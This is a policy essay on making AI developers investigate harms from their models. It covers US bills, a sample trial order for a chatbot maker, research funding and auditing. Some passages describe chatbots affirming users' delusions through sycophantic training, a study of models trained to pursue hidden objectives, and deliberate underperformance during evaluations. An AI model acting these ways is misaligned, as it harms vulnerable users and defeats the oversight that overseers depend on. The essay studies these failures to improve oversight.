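An instruction to "assess the risk of manipulation" is hard to follow and even harder to audit. It is better to require a developer to test whether people who discuss a false claim with the model come to believe it more often than people who read a human-written argument for it, and whether a particular safeguard reduces the difference. A developer can test both, and the results affect whether it should install the safeguard.

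Some questions have no accepted method for answering them yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a blueprint for federal rules because its audits and its evaluations of severe risks depend on methods that do not exist. A law can allow for this by accepting "nobody knows how to measure this" as an interim answer. The developer should then have to explain what it tried, fund or join work on a method, and act more cautiously until one exists.

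Deadlines should depend on how quickly the harm appears. Warner's bill would give the National Security Agency access to a model 21 days before release. That may be long enough to find out whether the model can break into a computer network, but it is too short to see whether a user deteriorates over several months. For slow harms, the law should set one deadline for starting the study and another for finishing it.

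Until the research results are available, the regulator can freeze new features, limit the number of users, forbid the developer to publish the weights, or stop the release. The choice should depend mainly on whether the developer could undo the damage by withdrawing the model.

### Three strengths of duty

The weakest version of the duty requires a developer to publish what it found but lets it decide whether to proceed. Most of the FRONTIER Act works this way, since a company could publish its assessment and release the model on the same day. The bill goes further for the largest developers, which would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether they are controlling catastrophic risk well enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it.

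The middle option is conditional release. Experience with medicines suggests three conditions: the study must already be under way, the number of users must be limited, and permission must expire unless the developer renews it. Developers sometimes meet some of these conditions voluntarily. For example, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 after the model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities.

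The strictest version of the duty forbids release until the developer has shown what the law requires. The White House considered this after Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". But according to CSIS, the order issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access.

Several bills in Congress would restrict release by law, but what they require a developer to show varies a great deal.

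| Bill | Introduced | What must happen before release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July 2026 | The developer publishes its risk assessments, at the latest on the day of release | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) | July 2026 | The NSA gets access 21 days earlier | At least $100,000 a day |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | September 2025 | The developer takes part in federal testing | At least $1 million a day |
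| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) | September 2026 | A pause ends and the developer obtains a charter | Up to 20 years in prison |

The Risk Evaluation Act, written by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could release such a model without complying. But developers would comply simply by taking part, so they could release a model even if it failed every test. The department would send Congress a plan for permanent rules within a year, so the bill is best understood as a way of gathering evidence for a later law. MIRI, a research institute that wants much tighter control of AI, still welcomed the bill as "an exciting step" in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025).

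Warner's bill has the same limitation. It would give the NSA time to look at a model and offer voluntary security advice, but the agency could not refuse permission.

The superintelligence bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is much stricter. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban anyone from building it. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that work on other systems above 10²⁵ operations would also stop at once. That work could resume only when a new federal department had staff and rules, and companies would then need a charter. No test result, however good, would let a developer resume work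 during the pause.

The bill also bans any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that this would outlaw models already in use, since the sponsors say current models can automate AI research. The sponsors would probably reply that this capability is why they want a pause.

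The precursor rule could also discourage developers from investigating. It would make it illegal even to possess a system with one of the traits, so a developer that tested for them might discover that it was committing a crime. The bill partly counteracts this by punishing recklessness as well as intent, because a developer that suspected a trait and refused to check could also be guilty. To encourage testing, a drafter should protect developers that find a trait, report it promptly and secure the model.

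None of these bills has become law, and any not passed by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027 will lapse. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. At state level, CSIS found that the most demanding proposals failed while lighter ones passed. Casar now wants a narrower bill against AI that designs better AI in the next Congress.

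Lawmakers can vary the strength of the duty with the type of harm. Requiring developers to publish a report may be enough when a harm shows up quickly and the developer can fix it. Conditional release suits harms that appear slowly but stop when people stop using the product. If the harm could be both enormous and irreversible, the developer should have to make the case that the product is safe before releasing it.

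### An order to a chatbot maker

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with 20 million regular users. Over four months, relatives and doctors send the company nine reports of users whose delusions became much worse during weeks of long conversations with the chatbot. In the transcripts, the chatbot often agrees with the delusions.

The company can learn almost nothing from nine reports about how common the problem is. If 2 in every 10,000 users suffer such a decline in any six-month period, the company should expect 4,000 cases even if its chatbot caused none of them. But the chatbot could plausibly contribute, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and training on those ratings can produce a chatbot that agrees too readily. Together, the reports and this explanation are enough to justify a study.

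Suppose the chatbot raises the rate from 2 to 3 per 10,000. That would be 2,000 extra cases every six months. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the company needs this many users in each of two groups:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.0002 and p₂ = 0.0003, each group would need a sample of about 392,000. The company would expect about 78 cases in the first group and 118 in the second.

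Interviewing 784,000 people is impractical, so software has to search their conversations for signs of delusions. If it misses one case in ten, each group must grow to about 436,000 users. If it also wrongly flags one healthy user in 1,000, false alarms will far outnumber real cases, and comparing the number of flags in each group would need about 2.4 million users per group. Having clinicians read the conversations of everyone the software flags, roughly 1,070 people, would take fewer resources.

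The regulator's order might read as follows.

1. Within 30 days, the company must search its complaints, staff messages and existing chat records for similar cases, and report what it finds.
2. Within 60 days, it must start a six-month trial with at least 436,000 consenting adults in each group. Chance decides whether a user gets the current chatbot or a version trained not to affirm delusions.
3. The trial must show how many more users decline seriously on the current version, and whether the difference grows with the length of their conversations.
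4. Clinicians who do not know which version a user had must confirm each case. The company must then move that user to the cautious version and offer help.
5. Until the trial ends, the company may not launch features meant to prolong conversations.
6. An independent safety board must see the results every month, and may stop the trial.
7. Within 270 days, the company must publish the results. If the current version is worse, the company must withdraw it within 14 days. If the trial rules out an increase of 1 case per 10,000, the order ends. Otherwise the company may either withdraw the current version or extend the trial by six months.

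The trial doesn't expose anyone to a new danger, because all the participants were already using the current chatbot. It tests whether this design does harm, which is what the company has to decide, but not whether chatbots in general cause psychosis. It could also understate the harm if people who are becoming suspicious of the company refuse to take part.

The company might prefer to switch everyone to the cautious version at once. If that version is just as useful, the regulator should allow the switch, since the trial would no longer affect any decision. The trial is worth running if the cautious version has real drawbacks, such as refusing to help novelists or treating religious users as ill.

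A company with 300,000 users could not run this trial, but it could still search its records, read the worrying transcripts, and join a study with other companies.

Lange points out that an obligation to know also gives the developer power over its users, because the developer must watch them more closely to detect what they can't see themselves. This order would have the company's software look for signs of mental illness in private conversations. The order should therefore forbid the company to use the results for anything outside the study, such as advertising, and require it to delete them when the study ends.

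### When there are no cases to count

Nobody can run such a trial for an engineered pandemic, because there is no baseline rate of AI-assisted pandemics to compare with and even one would be unacceptable.

The available figures come from expert judgement. On average, the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave a 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no further precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The researchers caution that such numbers summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. This is a problem for the FRONTIER Act, which would have outside organisations weigh a model's expected benefits against the probability and size of a catastrophe. Two organisations could read the same test results and reach opposite conclusions because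 they started from different guesses.

An investigator can still study steps on the way to the catastrophe. Suppose 20 per cent of biology students can plan a difficult but harmless laboratory procedure using only the internet, and the worry is that a model would raise this to 40 per cent. By the same formula, about 79 students per group would be enough to detect the rise. The study can be far smaller than the chatbot trial because the effect is large and success is common. But it measures only one step, so someone still has to argue that better planning makes an attack more likely, and that argument could be wrong even if the experiment is perfect.

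The law should therefore require the developer to show something that investigators can observe. For example, the developer could have to show that the model raises the students' success rate by no more than a stated amount, and that skilled attackers failed to get past its safeguards. The developer should also have to publish the reasoning that connects these results to the danger, so that critics can challenge it.

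### Research that is itself dangerous

Some investigations produce knowledge that could do harm. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, which protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets.

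In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that the companies had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

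Goldwasser's argument is persuasive for cryptography. A weakness in a code exists whether or not anyone looks for it, and people won't know to replace the code until someone tells them it is broken. The argument is less persuasive for a new pathogen, which might never exist if no one made it. A duty to investigate should favour research that finds existing weaknesses, and should never require a developer to create a new danger just to measure it.

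Developers can often avoid dangerous experiments. To learn whether a model is good at breaking codes, testers can give it deliberately weakened ones, or old ones that cryptographers have already broken. They need to attack a code that people rely on only if these tests leave an important question open. In that case, a named team should tell the regulator its plan, get approval from an outside reviewer, and then do the work on isolated computers.

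Independent cryptographers with security clearance and whoever maintains the affected systems should see the findings, along with the NSA. The NSA has the expertise, but it both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, so it may want to keep a weakness secret for its own use.

Current bills contain parts of a rule on publication. Warner's bill would let the NSA limit what outside researchers publish as far as necessary to protect classified information or companies' proprietary information. That could leave the NSA unable to limit publication of a dangerous finding that was neither classified nor proprietary, while a company might try to suppress an embarrassing result by calling it proprietary. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because it would let a developer redact its published reports to protect public safety, but require it to describe and justify each redaction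 and give the government the full text.

If the developer finds a weakness in a widely used code, it could first tell the people who can repair it, then announce which systems are affected and what to use instead, and publish the method of attack only after most users have switched. Switching can take years, and someone else may find the same weakness in the meantime. The regulator should therefore review at fixed intervals whether to keep the method secret, and end the secrecy early if there are signs that attackers already know about the weakness.

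## Who pays for the research and who carries it out

In the example order to a chatbot maker, the company would pay for the trial and run most of it. Lawmakers often give both jobs to the same party without discussing whether they should. One US chemicals regulation (eCFR) defines a test's sponsor as whoever will "design, direct and finance" it.

It is usually fair to charge the company for the research, because it profits from the product being studied. But letting the company control the study is harder to justify, because whoever controls a study chooses what to compare, how long the study runs, and often what to publish.

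### How sponsorship affects results

Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when companies study their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers, compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors.

| Finding | Risk ratio, company-sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
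|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored studies would. The last row shows that conclusions matched the data less often in sponsored studies.

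The row on harms matters most for a duty to investigate, but its estimate is the least certain. It is based on four papers, and the interval includes no effect, a large effect, and an effect in the opposite direction.

Some of the difference in effectiveness may be innocent, since companies prefer to pay for trials of products they already expect to work. The usual measures of study quality don't explain the difference. Sponsored studies assigned patients at random and followed them up about as well as other studies did, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment.

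A company can run a trial without error and still get a favorable result by choosing a convenient question. It might compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival, or stop the trial before slow side effects appear. Merck's VIGOR trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule out the theory that naproxen was protecting people. An inspector who checked only whether the staff had followed the protocol would miss these problems.

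An AI developer has even more freedom of this kind. It can choose which benchmark to run, how hard to probe the model, and which of several versions to test, and try many combinations in an afternoon. The same opportunities for bias exist in AI, though the ratios from medicine may not carry over.

Making researchers commit to their main question in advance seems to help. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers began to register trials publicly, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. Other things also changed in those years, and most of these were not company trials, but the drop is very large.

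Access to the raw data also helps, because outsiders can repeat the analysis. Andreas Lundh, who led the Cochrane review, made this point when an earlier edition came out, according to Lab Online's *Industry sponsorship leads to bias in reported findings of clinical trials*. Neither measure fixes a badly chosen question. That requires someone other than the sponsor to design the study or at least approve the design.

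### Four ways to pay

| Model | Who pays | Who controls the study | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company study | The company | The company | It can choose a flattering design |
| Shared study | Competitors, in proportion to sales | The companies, usually through one of them | All of them may want the same answer |
| Fee or levy | The industry | A regulator, if the money covers research | Legislators can let the fee lapse or divert the money |
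| Joint fund | Industry and government | An independent board and committees | It is slow, and sponsors can leave |

Shared studies stop competitors from benefiting for free when one of them pays for a test. Under the American rules in the eCFR's *Data Reimbursement* (1983), every company covered by a testing rule must either do the test or get an exemption and pay part of the cost. The companies try to agree on the shares privately. If they can't, any of them can ask for a hearing before an arbitrator, who starts from this formula:

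R = C × Vₓ ÷ Vₜ

Here *R* is what company X owes, *C* is the total cost of testing, *Vₓ* is the amount of the chemical that X made or imported, and *Vₜ* is the amount that all the companies made or imported. If a study costs $300,000, a company that made or imported 60 per cent of the chemical owes $180,000 and one that made or imported 10 per cent owes $30,000. The arbitrator may depart from the formula, for example if one company's customers are far more exposed than another's. The obligation to pay lasts at least five years after the last test results come in, so a company can't avoid it by waiting for a rival to finish the tests.

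The European Union goes further and expects all companies that register the same substance to submit their data jointly. A regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires them to share the costs in a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory manner". The European Commission adopted the regulation because earlier arrangements had worked badly, especially for small and medium-sized companies. Since January 2016, a company that wants to join a registration has had the right to see a breakdown of the study and administrative costs behind the price (AgroPages' *EU clarifies REACH data-sharing principles*, 2016). The cost-sharing agreement should also adjust every company's share when a new one joins, according to HBW Insight's *EC Adopts Reg Clarifying REACH Joint Submission, Data-Sharing Duties*.

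Chatbot makers could split the cost of a study in the same way, by number of users instead of tonnes. If a $5 million study of chatbots and delusions covered companies with 20 million, 5 million and 300,000 users, they would owe about $3.95 million, $990,000 and $59,000. The split would be unfair if one chatbot were much more likely than the others to affirm delusions, so an arbitrator should be able to adjust it once the results are in.

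Cost sharing leaves the industry in control, whereas a fee can pay for public officials instead. When EPA sets fees under the Toxic Substances Control Act, it must consider its own costs and what the company can afford, and the money goes into a dedicated Treasury fund (statute text on govinfo). EPA must review the fees every three years after consulting those who may have to pay them (EPA's *Fees for the Administration of the Toxic Substances Control Act*). The fees help pay for EPA's work on chemicals, but companies still pay for the tests. The fees lapse unless Congress keeps renewing them.

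### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston is the longest-running attempt to take industry's money without giving industry control. Car makers and the EPA set it up in 1980 because they needed research on vehicle exhaust that both would believe. As of 2000, it typically received half its money from the EPA and half from 28 manufacturers and marketers of vehicles and engines.

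Sponsors have to approve the members of HEI's board, but the members can't be affiliated with a sponsor. The board appoints two committees of scientists, who can't be affiliated with one either. According to the Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) and the Health Effects Institute's *HEI's Research and Review Processes*, a study goes through these steps:

1. HEI asks its sponsors, other officials, campaign groups and scientists what it most needs to find out, and writes a five-year plan.
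2. The Research Committee picks a topic from the plan and invites scientists to apply.
3. Outside experts score the applications. The committee chooses among the best, and the board checks that the selection was fair.
4. The committee follows the work through progress reports and site visits. If a study involves human subjects or is likely to influence regulation, an outside auditor examines it halfway through.
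5. When the scientists hand in their final report, the Research Committee's role ends. The Review Committee, which had no part in choosing the study, evaluates it and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.
6. HEI publishes the report and the commentary together, whatever the result, and makes the data available as far as confidentiality allows.

HEI gives the final judgement of a study to a separate committee, because people who choose a study and supervise it for three years naturally want it to have been a good idea. HEI also never recommends policies, which makes it easier for opponents to keep funding it together.

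Sponsors still influence which questions HEI studies, through the five-year plan. If EPA and the car makers both preferred to avoid a subject, HEI might be slow to reach it. The process is also slow. When Congress's auditors examined HEI in 1986, it had 49 projects under way at an estimated cost of $15 million and had completed four (GAO's *Air Quality Standards*).

### The Six Cities reanalysis

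HEI's hardest test began with a study it had not funded. Harvard researchers followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that the death rate in the most polluted city, Steubenville in Ohio, was 26 per cent higher than in the cleanest, after adjusting for smoking and other differences. They linked the deaths to fine particles, which come largely from burning fuel. An American Cancer Society study of about 552,000 people found a similar pattern, with a difference of 17 per cent.

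In 1997 the EPA relied on both studies to set new limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress questioned the findings, and some demanded the raw data. Publishing the records would have broken the researchers' promise of confidentiality to the participants, but without them critics could continue to suspect serious problems with the research.

Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked HEI to arrange an independent reanalysis and agreed to open their data to whichever team it chose. HEI's board appointed an expert panel, which selected a group led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa through a competition. An advisory board that included interested parties suggested questions at the start, and a separate panel reviewed the finished work.

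Krewski's team first checked the original records and repeated the calculations. They found that the Harvard study had left out 928 person-years of observation and 14 deaths, but including these made little difference. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) reports an increase in deaths of 28 per cent instead of 26, and in the larger study 18 per cent instead of 17.

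The team then tested the result by adding variables that the original researchers had not used, such as physical activity and marital status, and by adjusting for the similarity of neighbouring cities. The link between particles and deaths remained, though some of the adjustments weakened it. The link was stronger among people who had not finished high school. Sulfur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, was also associated with deaths, and including it weakened the link with particles. Krewski's team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible.

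Car makers had therefore helped pay for an inquiry that supported the evidence behind a regulation many in industry had opposed. The inquiry also raised a complication that EPA may not have wanted, since the agency's standard singled out particles. Probably neither side would have accepted the same report from the other's own scientists.

The argument about confidential data continued after the reanalysis. In January 2021 EPA finalised a rule that would have given less weight to studies whose data outsiders couldn't examine, but a court struck it down within weeks. HEI had already shown that a trusted team can examine private records without publishing them. The same method would suit a study of chatbot transcripts, which are at least as private as medical files.

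### HEI's funding now

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) says it "typically" receives balanced funding from EPA and vehicle makers, but its latest accounts look less balanced. *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows that EPA's grants for the main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributed $5.3 million, about the same as before. Some of the industry money may have come from oil and gas companies, since HEI Energy's *Sponsors* lists ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and Halliburton as supporters of a separate energy programme.

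Part of the fall comes from a gap between EPA grants. The previous grant, worth $25 million over five years, ended in March 2025 (EPA's *Health Effect Institute (HEI)*), and the next one began that September. The new grant is worth $15 million over five years, a cut from $5 million to $3 million a year, according to HigherGov, a website that tracks federal awards. EPA also moved to dissolve its own research office in 2025 (E&E News' *RFK Jr. wants more air pollution research*).

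EPA's total payments to HEI rose slightly that year because it paid $5.1 million under contracts for energy research. HEI still spent more than it took in, $15.7 million against $13.3 million, and says it is looking for more sponsors.

If vehicle makers keep paying as much as they used to, they will become the larger partner in the main programme. That would make HEI easier to attack, but it need not change the results as long as sponsors don't help choose or review studies. The greater danger is that a sponsor could leave, because HEI's scientists know that an institute with two voluntary funders can't easily afford to lose one.

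### What AI developers spend

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to give the people responsible for managing systemic risk appropriate resources. Measure 8.2 lists staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Including computing power is sensible, because a well-staffed safety team can still wait weeks for chips that the product teams are using. But "appropriate" doesn't specify an amount, and the resources stay inside the company.

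In the 2024 paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. For a developer with an annual research budget of $9 billion, that would be at least $3 billion.

A fixed share is easy to announce and compare, and it grows with the company, but it is much harder to audit. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could reach a third by relabelling work it already does. Because the share measures only spending, a developer could also meet the target without ever studying whether its chatbot worsens delusions.

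Outsiders can't check such a target at present, because neither the Code nor California's SB 53 requires developers to publish what they spend on safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that, and OpenAI disbanded it the same month. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk as the company acquired more. A percentage target should therefore specify what it is a percentage of, and in which year.

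Funds for outside researchers are small compared with these sums. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities.

Some of the support comes in kind. Amazon's cloud business offered researchers in the Alignment Project up to £5 million of computing credits. For many experiments, access to a model or to chips is more useful than cash, since a grant can't buy access to a developer's weights. But a developer can withdraw access, and researchers who hope to keep it may avoid awkward questions. Credits also cost the seller less than their face value, which includes its profit. If a law lets developers pay partly in kind, it should count the credits at cost and let an independent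 body decide who receives them.

### A levy on AI revenue

A levy would raise money for outside research without depending on voluntary contributions. For example, each developer could pay 0.1 per cent of its annual AI revenue above $500 million, the threshold for large developers in SB 53.

| Developer | AI revenue ($m) | Revenue above $500m | Levy ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 59,500 | 59.5 |
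| B | 30,000 | 29,500 | 29.5 |
| C | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9.5 |
| D | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100,400 | 98,500 | 98.5 |

If the companies passed on the whole cost, a customer paying $20 a month would pay at most two cents more. The yield is more than six times HEI's annual spending. At rough prices, it might buy the following.

| Purchase | Cost ($m) |
|---|---|
| 75 technical staff at $400,000 each | 30 |
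| 50 outside studies at $600,000 each | 30 |
| 6.7 million hours on AI chips at $3 an hour | 20 |
| Administration, at HEI's share of about 12 per cent | 12 |
| Reserve | 6.5 |

If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the computing time comes to about 10²⁵ operations. That is a lot for testing finished models, and enough to train one model at the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but not at California's. The fund could therefore test the largest models but not build its own copies to experiment on.

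Revenue is an awkward base for the levy. Google, for example, puts AI into products that earn money from advertising, so someone would have to decide how much of that income counts. A developer that used a powerful model only internally would pay nothing. A charge based on the computing power used in training would cover that developer but miss one that earned a large income from an old model. A drafter could set the levy at whichever of the two amounts is higher.

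The money should go to a body with HEI's structure, with separate committees to choose and review studies. The law should fix the levy rate for at least five years. Developers that pay the levy should still have to investigate their own products. Otherwise developer A could pay $59.5 million and never investigate its own product.

### When only the developer has the expertise

The levy could easily pay for the clinicians in the chatbot trial. If a clinician took three hours to read each flagged user's conversations, at $200 an hour, covering all 1,070 users would cost about $640,000. But the fund couldn't run that trial without the company, which has the users and the software. The developer's engineers may be the only people who know how to run some experiments, such as retraining a frontier model without one part of its data.

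HEI's rule against affiliation would also be hard to copy. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work or used to work for a developer, or own shares in one. A committee that excluded all of them might be impartial but unable to tell a good experiment from a bad one. A more practical rule would bar current employees and shareholders from voting but let them give evidence in public, and would admit former employees after a waiting period.

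The developer can then run the experiment without controlling it. In a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, the committee would choose the tasks, the version of the model, the number of attempts and the result that would count as worrying, and register these choices before the work began. The developer's engineers would run the test, and the complete logs, including those from failed and abandoned runs, would go straight to the committee. Outside scientists would analyze the results, and the developer could publish a reply but not change the report.

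Engineers could still spoil the test by not trying very hard, and the committee might not be able to tell from the logs. It can check for this by giving them a second model in which outsiders have hidden a dangerous ability. If the engineers fail to find it, their failure to find one in the first model is weak evidence that none exists there. The committee could also have another team repeat a random tenth of the runs on the developer's own machines.

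These precautions take time, and a model may be on sale for only a few months before a newer one replaces it. The Six Cities reanalysis ran from 1998 to 2000, which was acceptable because the question concerned the effects of breathing polluted air for decades. For urgent questions about a new model, the committee should write standard protocols in advance so that the developer can start testing on the day the model is ready. Slower questions that concern every developer, such as how months of conversation with a chatbot affect a lonely person, can go to the joint fund.

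## Checking that the investigation was done, and penalties if it was not

An outside committee can write a good protocol for testing an AI model, but the developer's engineers might skip parts of it or make up the results. They might also follow it perfectly and still miss the danger, because the protocol tests for something else. Each of these failures takes a different kind of check to catch.

### Procedure, results and questions

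Suppose the chatbot maker that had to run a trial on delusions has now filed its report. An auditor can check whether each group had at least 436,000 users, whether users were assigned to versions at random, and whether the clinicians didn't know which version each user got. Checking the procedure in this way mostly means comparing the company's records with the regulator's order.

Checking that the results are true takes more work. The auditor has to look beyond the report, for example by asking new clinicians to read a random sample of the conversations the software flagged and another of those it passed.

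The auditor can also ask whether the company studied the right question. Suppose the chatbot's worst effect is that lonely teenagers stop sleeping, but the trial enrolled only adults and looked only for delusions. The company could follow the order exactly and report true results without learning anything about the teenagers.

The choice of questions is the hardest part of an investigation to audit when nobody knows what the harm is. An auditor can check a procedure against its protocol and repeat a measurement, but she can't spot a missing question without some idea of what it would be about. An auditor with every document the breast implant manufacturers had in 1992 would have faulted them for not studying autoimmune disease but, like the manufacturers, would not have thought of lymphoma.

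A regulator can judge how well a developer searches for possible harms by testing its investigators. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could prompt the model but not see its weights or training data, failed. A regulator could give a developer's own investigators the same kind of test. Failure would be a serious warning, though success would show only that they can find the sort of thing somebody thought of hiding.

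An auditor can also check what the investigators examined and at what stage. Outside testers have often examined only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. An auditor who confirmed only that the tests took place could have missed that they came too late.

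### The laboratory that made up its results

In the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, did perhaps a third of the toxicology testing in the United States. In 1976 Adrian Gross, a scientist at the FDA, became suspicious of its rat study of the painkiller naproxen. Investigators found that the laboratory had recorded data for animals that were already dead. A faulty watering system had drowned animals, and some carcasses appear in the files only as "TBD", for "too badly decomposed". Technicians had also replaced dead animals with new ones without recording it.

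Government reviewers judged about seven in ten of the studies they checked to be invalid, so regulators lacked reliable safety data on many pesticides already in use. In 1983 a jury convicted three former managers of fraud.

Regulators had been reading the laboratory's final reports without comparing them with its raw data. Within months of Gross's discovery, the FDA proposed rules for good laboratory practice, which took effect in 1979. A laboratory must write its protocol before a study starts, put one named scientist in charge, and keep the raw data and tissue samples. Quality-assurance staff who are not working on the study must inspect it while it runs. FDA inspectors can then check the report against the data and can disqualify the laboratory.

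These rules make fraud harder, but a laboratory can follow all of them and still run a useless experiment. In 2009 John Peterson Myers and colleagues complained that regulators were favouring industry studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that mimics oestrogen, because the studies followed good laboratory practice. One of those studies used a strain of rat that hardly responds to oestrogen.

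Similar rules for AI would be easy to follow, because computers can log every prompt and answer automatically. A developer would have to register its test protocol, keep the logs of abandoned runs, and store a copy of the exact model version it tested so that someone else could repeat the test.

### Who pays the auditor

Good records don't help much if the person checking them wants to please the company. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where plants likely to pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor.

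Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants and picked 233 of them at random. For those plants they made four changes:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee.
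3. Independent technicians rechecked a random fifth of the readings, and the auditors knew that they would.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues had technicians measure pollution at both groups of plants, so they could compare the auditors' reports with those measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, a pattern that honest measurement errors would not produce.

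The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some auditors who worked for both groups of plants in the same year reported more honestly under the new rules than they did for the clients who had hired them, so the improvement didn't come from finding better auditors.

Pollution fell as well, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

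The four changes were made together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The rechecks alone would give an auditor a strong reason to be honest. If she falsifies ten readings, and each has a one in five chance of being rechecked, the chance that none is rechecked is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

Smoke is easier to audit than an AI model, since two technicians measuring the same chimney should get roughly the same reading. The reform also made auditors truthful only about the pollutants on their list and gave them no reason to look for others.

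### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first American law that requires audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire a third party to audit it annually. Each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat used to. The law's thresholds for computing power and revenue match California's.

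To limit bias, the Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. But a developer that dislikes this year's report can hire a different auditor next year, and the Act doesn't require anyone to recheck the auditor's work. A small amendment could have the state assign auditors at random from an approved list and pay them from the fees it already collects from developers.

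Auditors get all the information they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may make them read it on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. The audit report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the auditor's methods, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

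State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact their copy too. That makes it hard to judge whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a failure.

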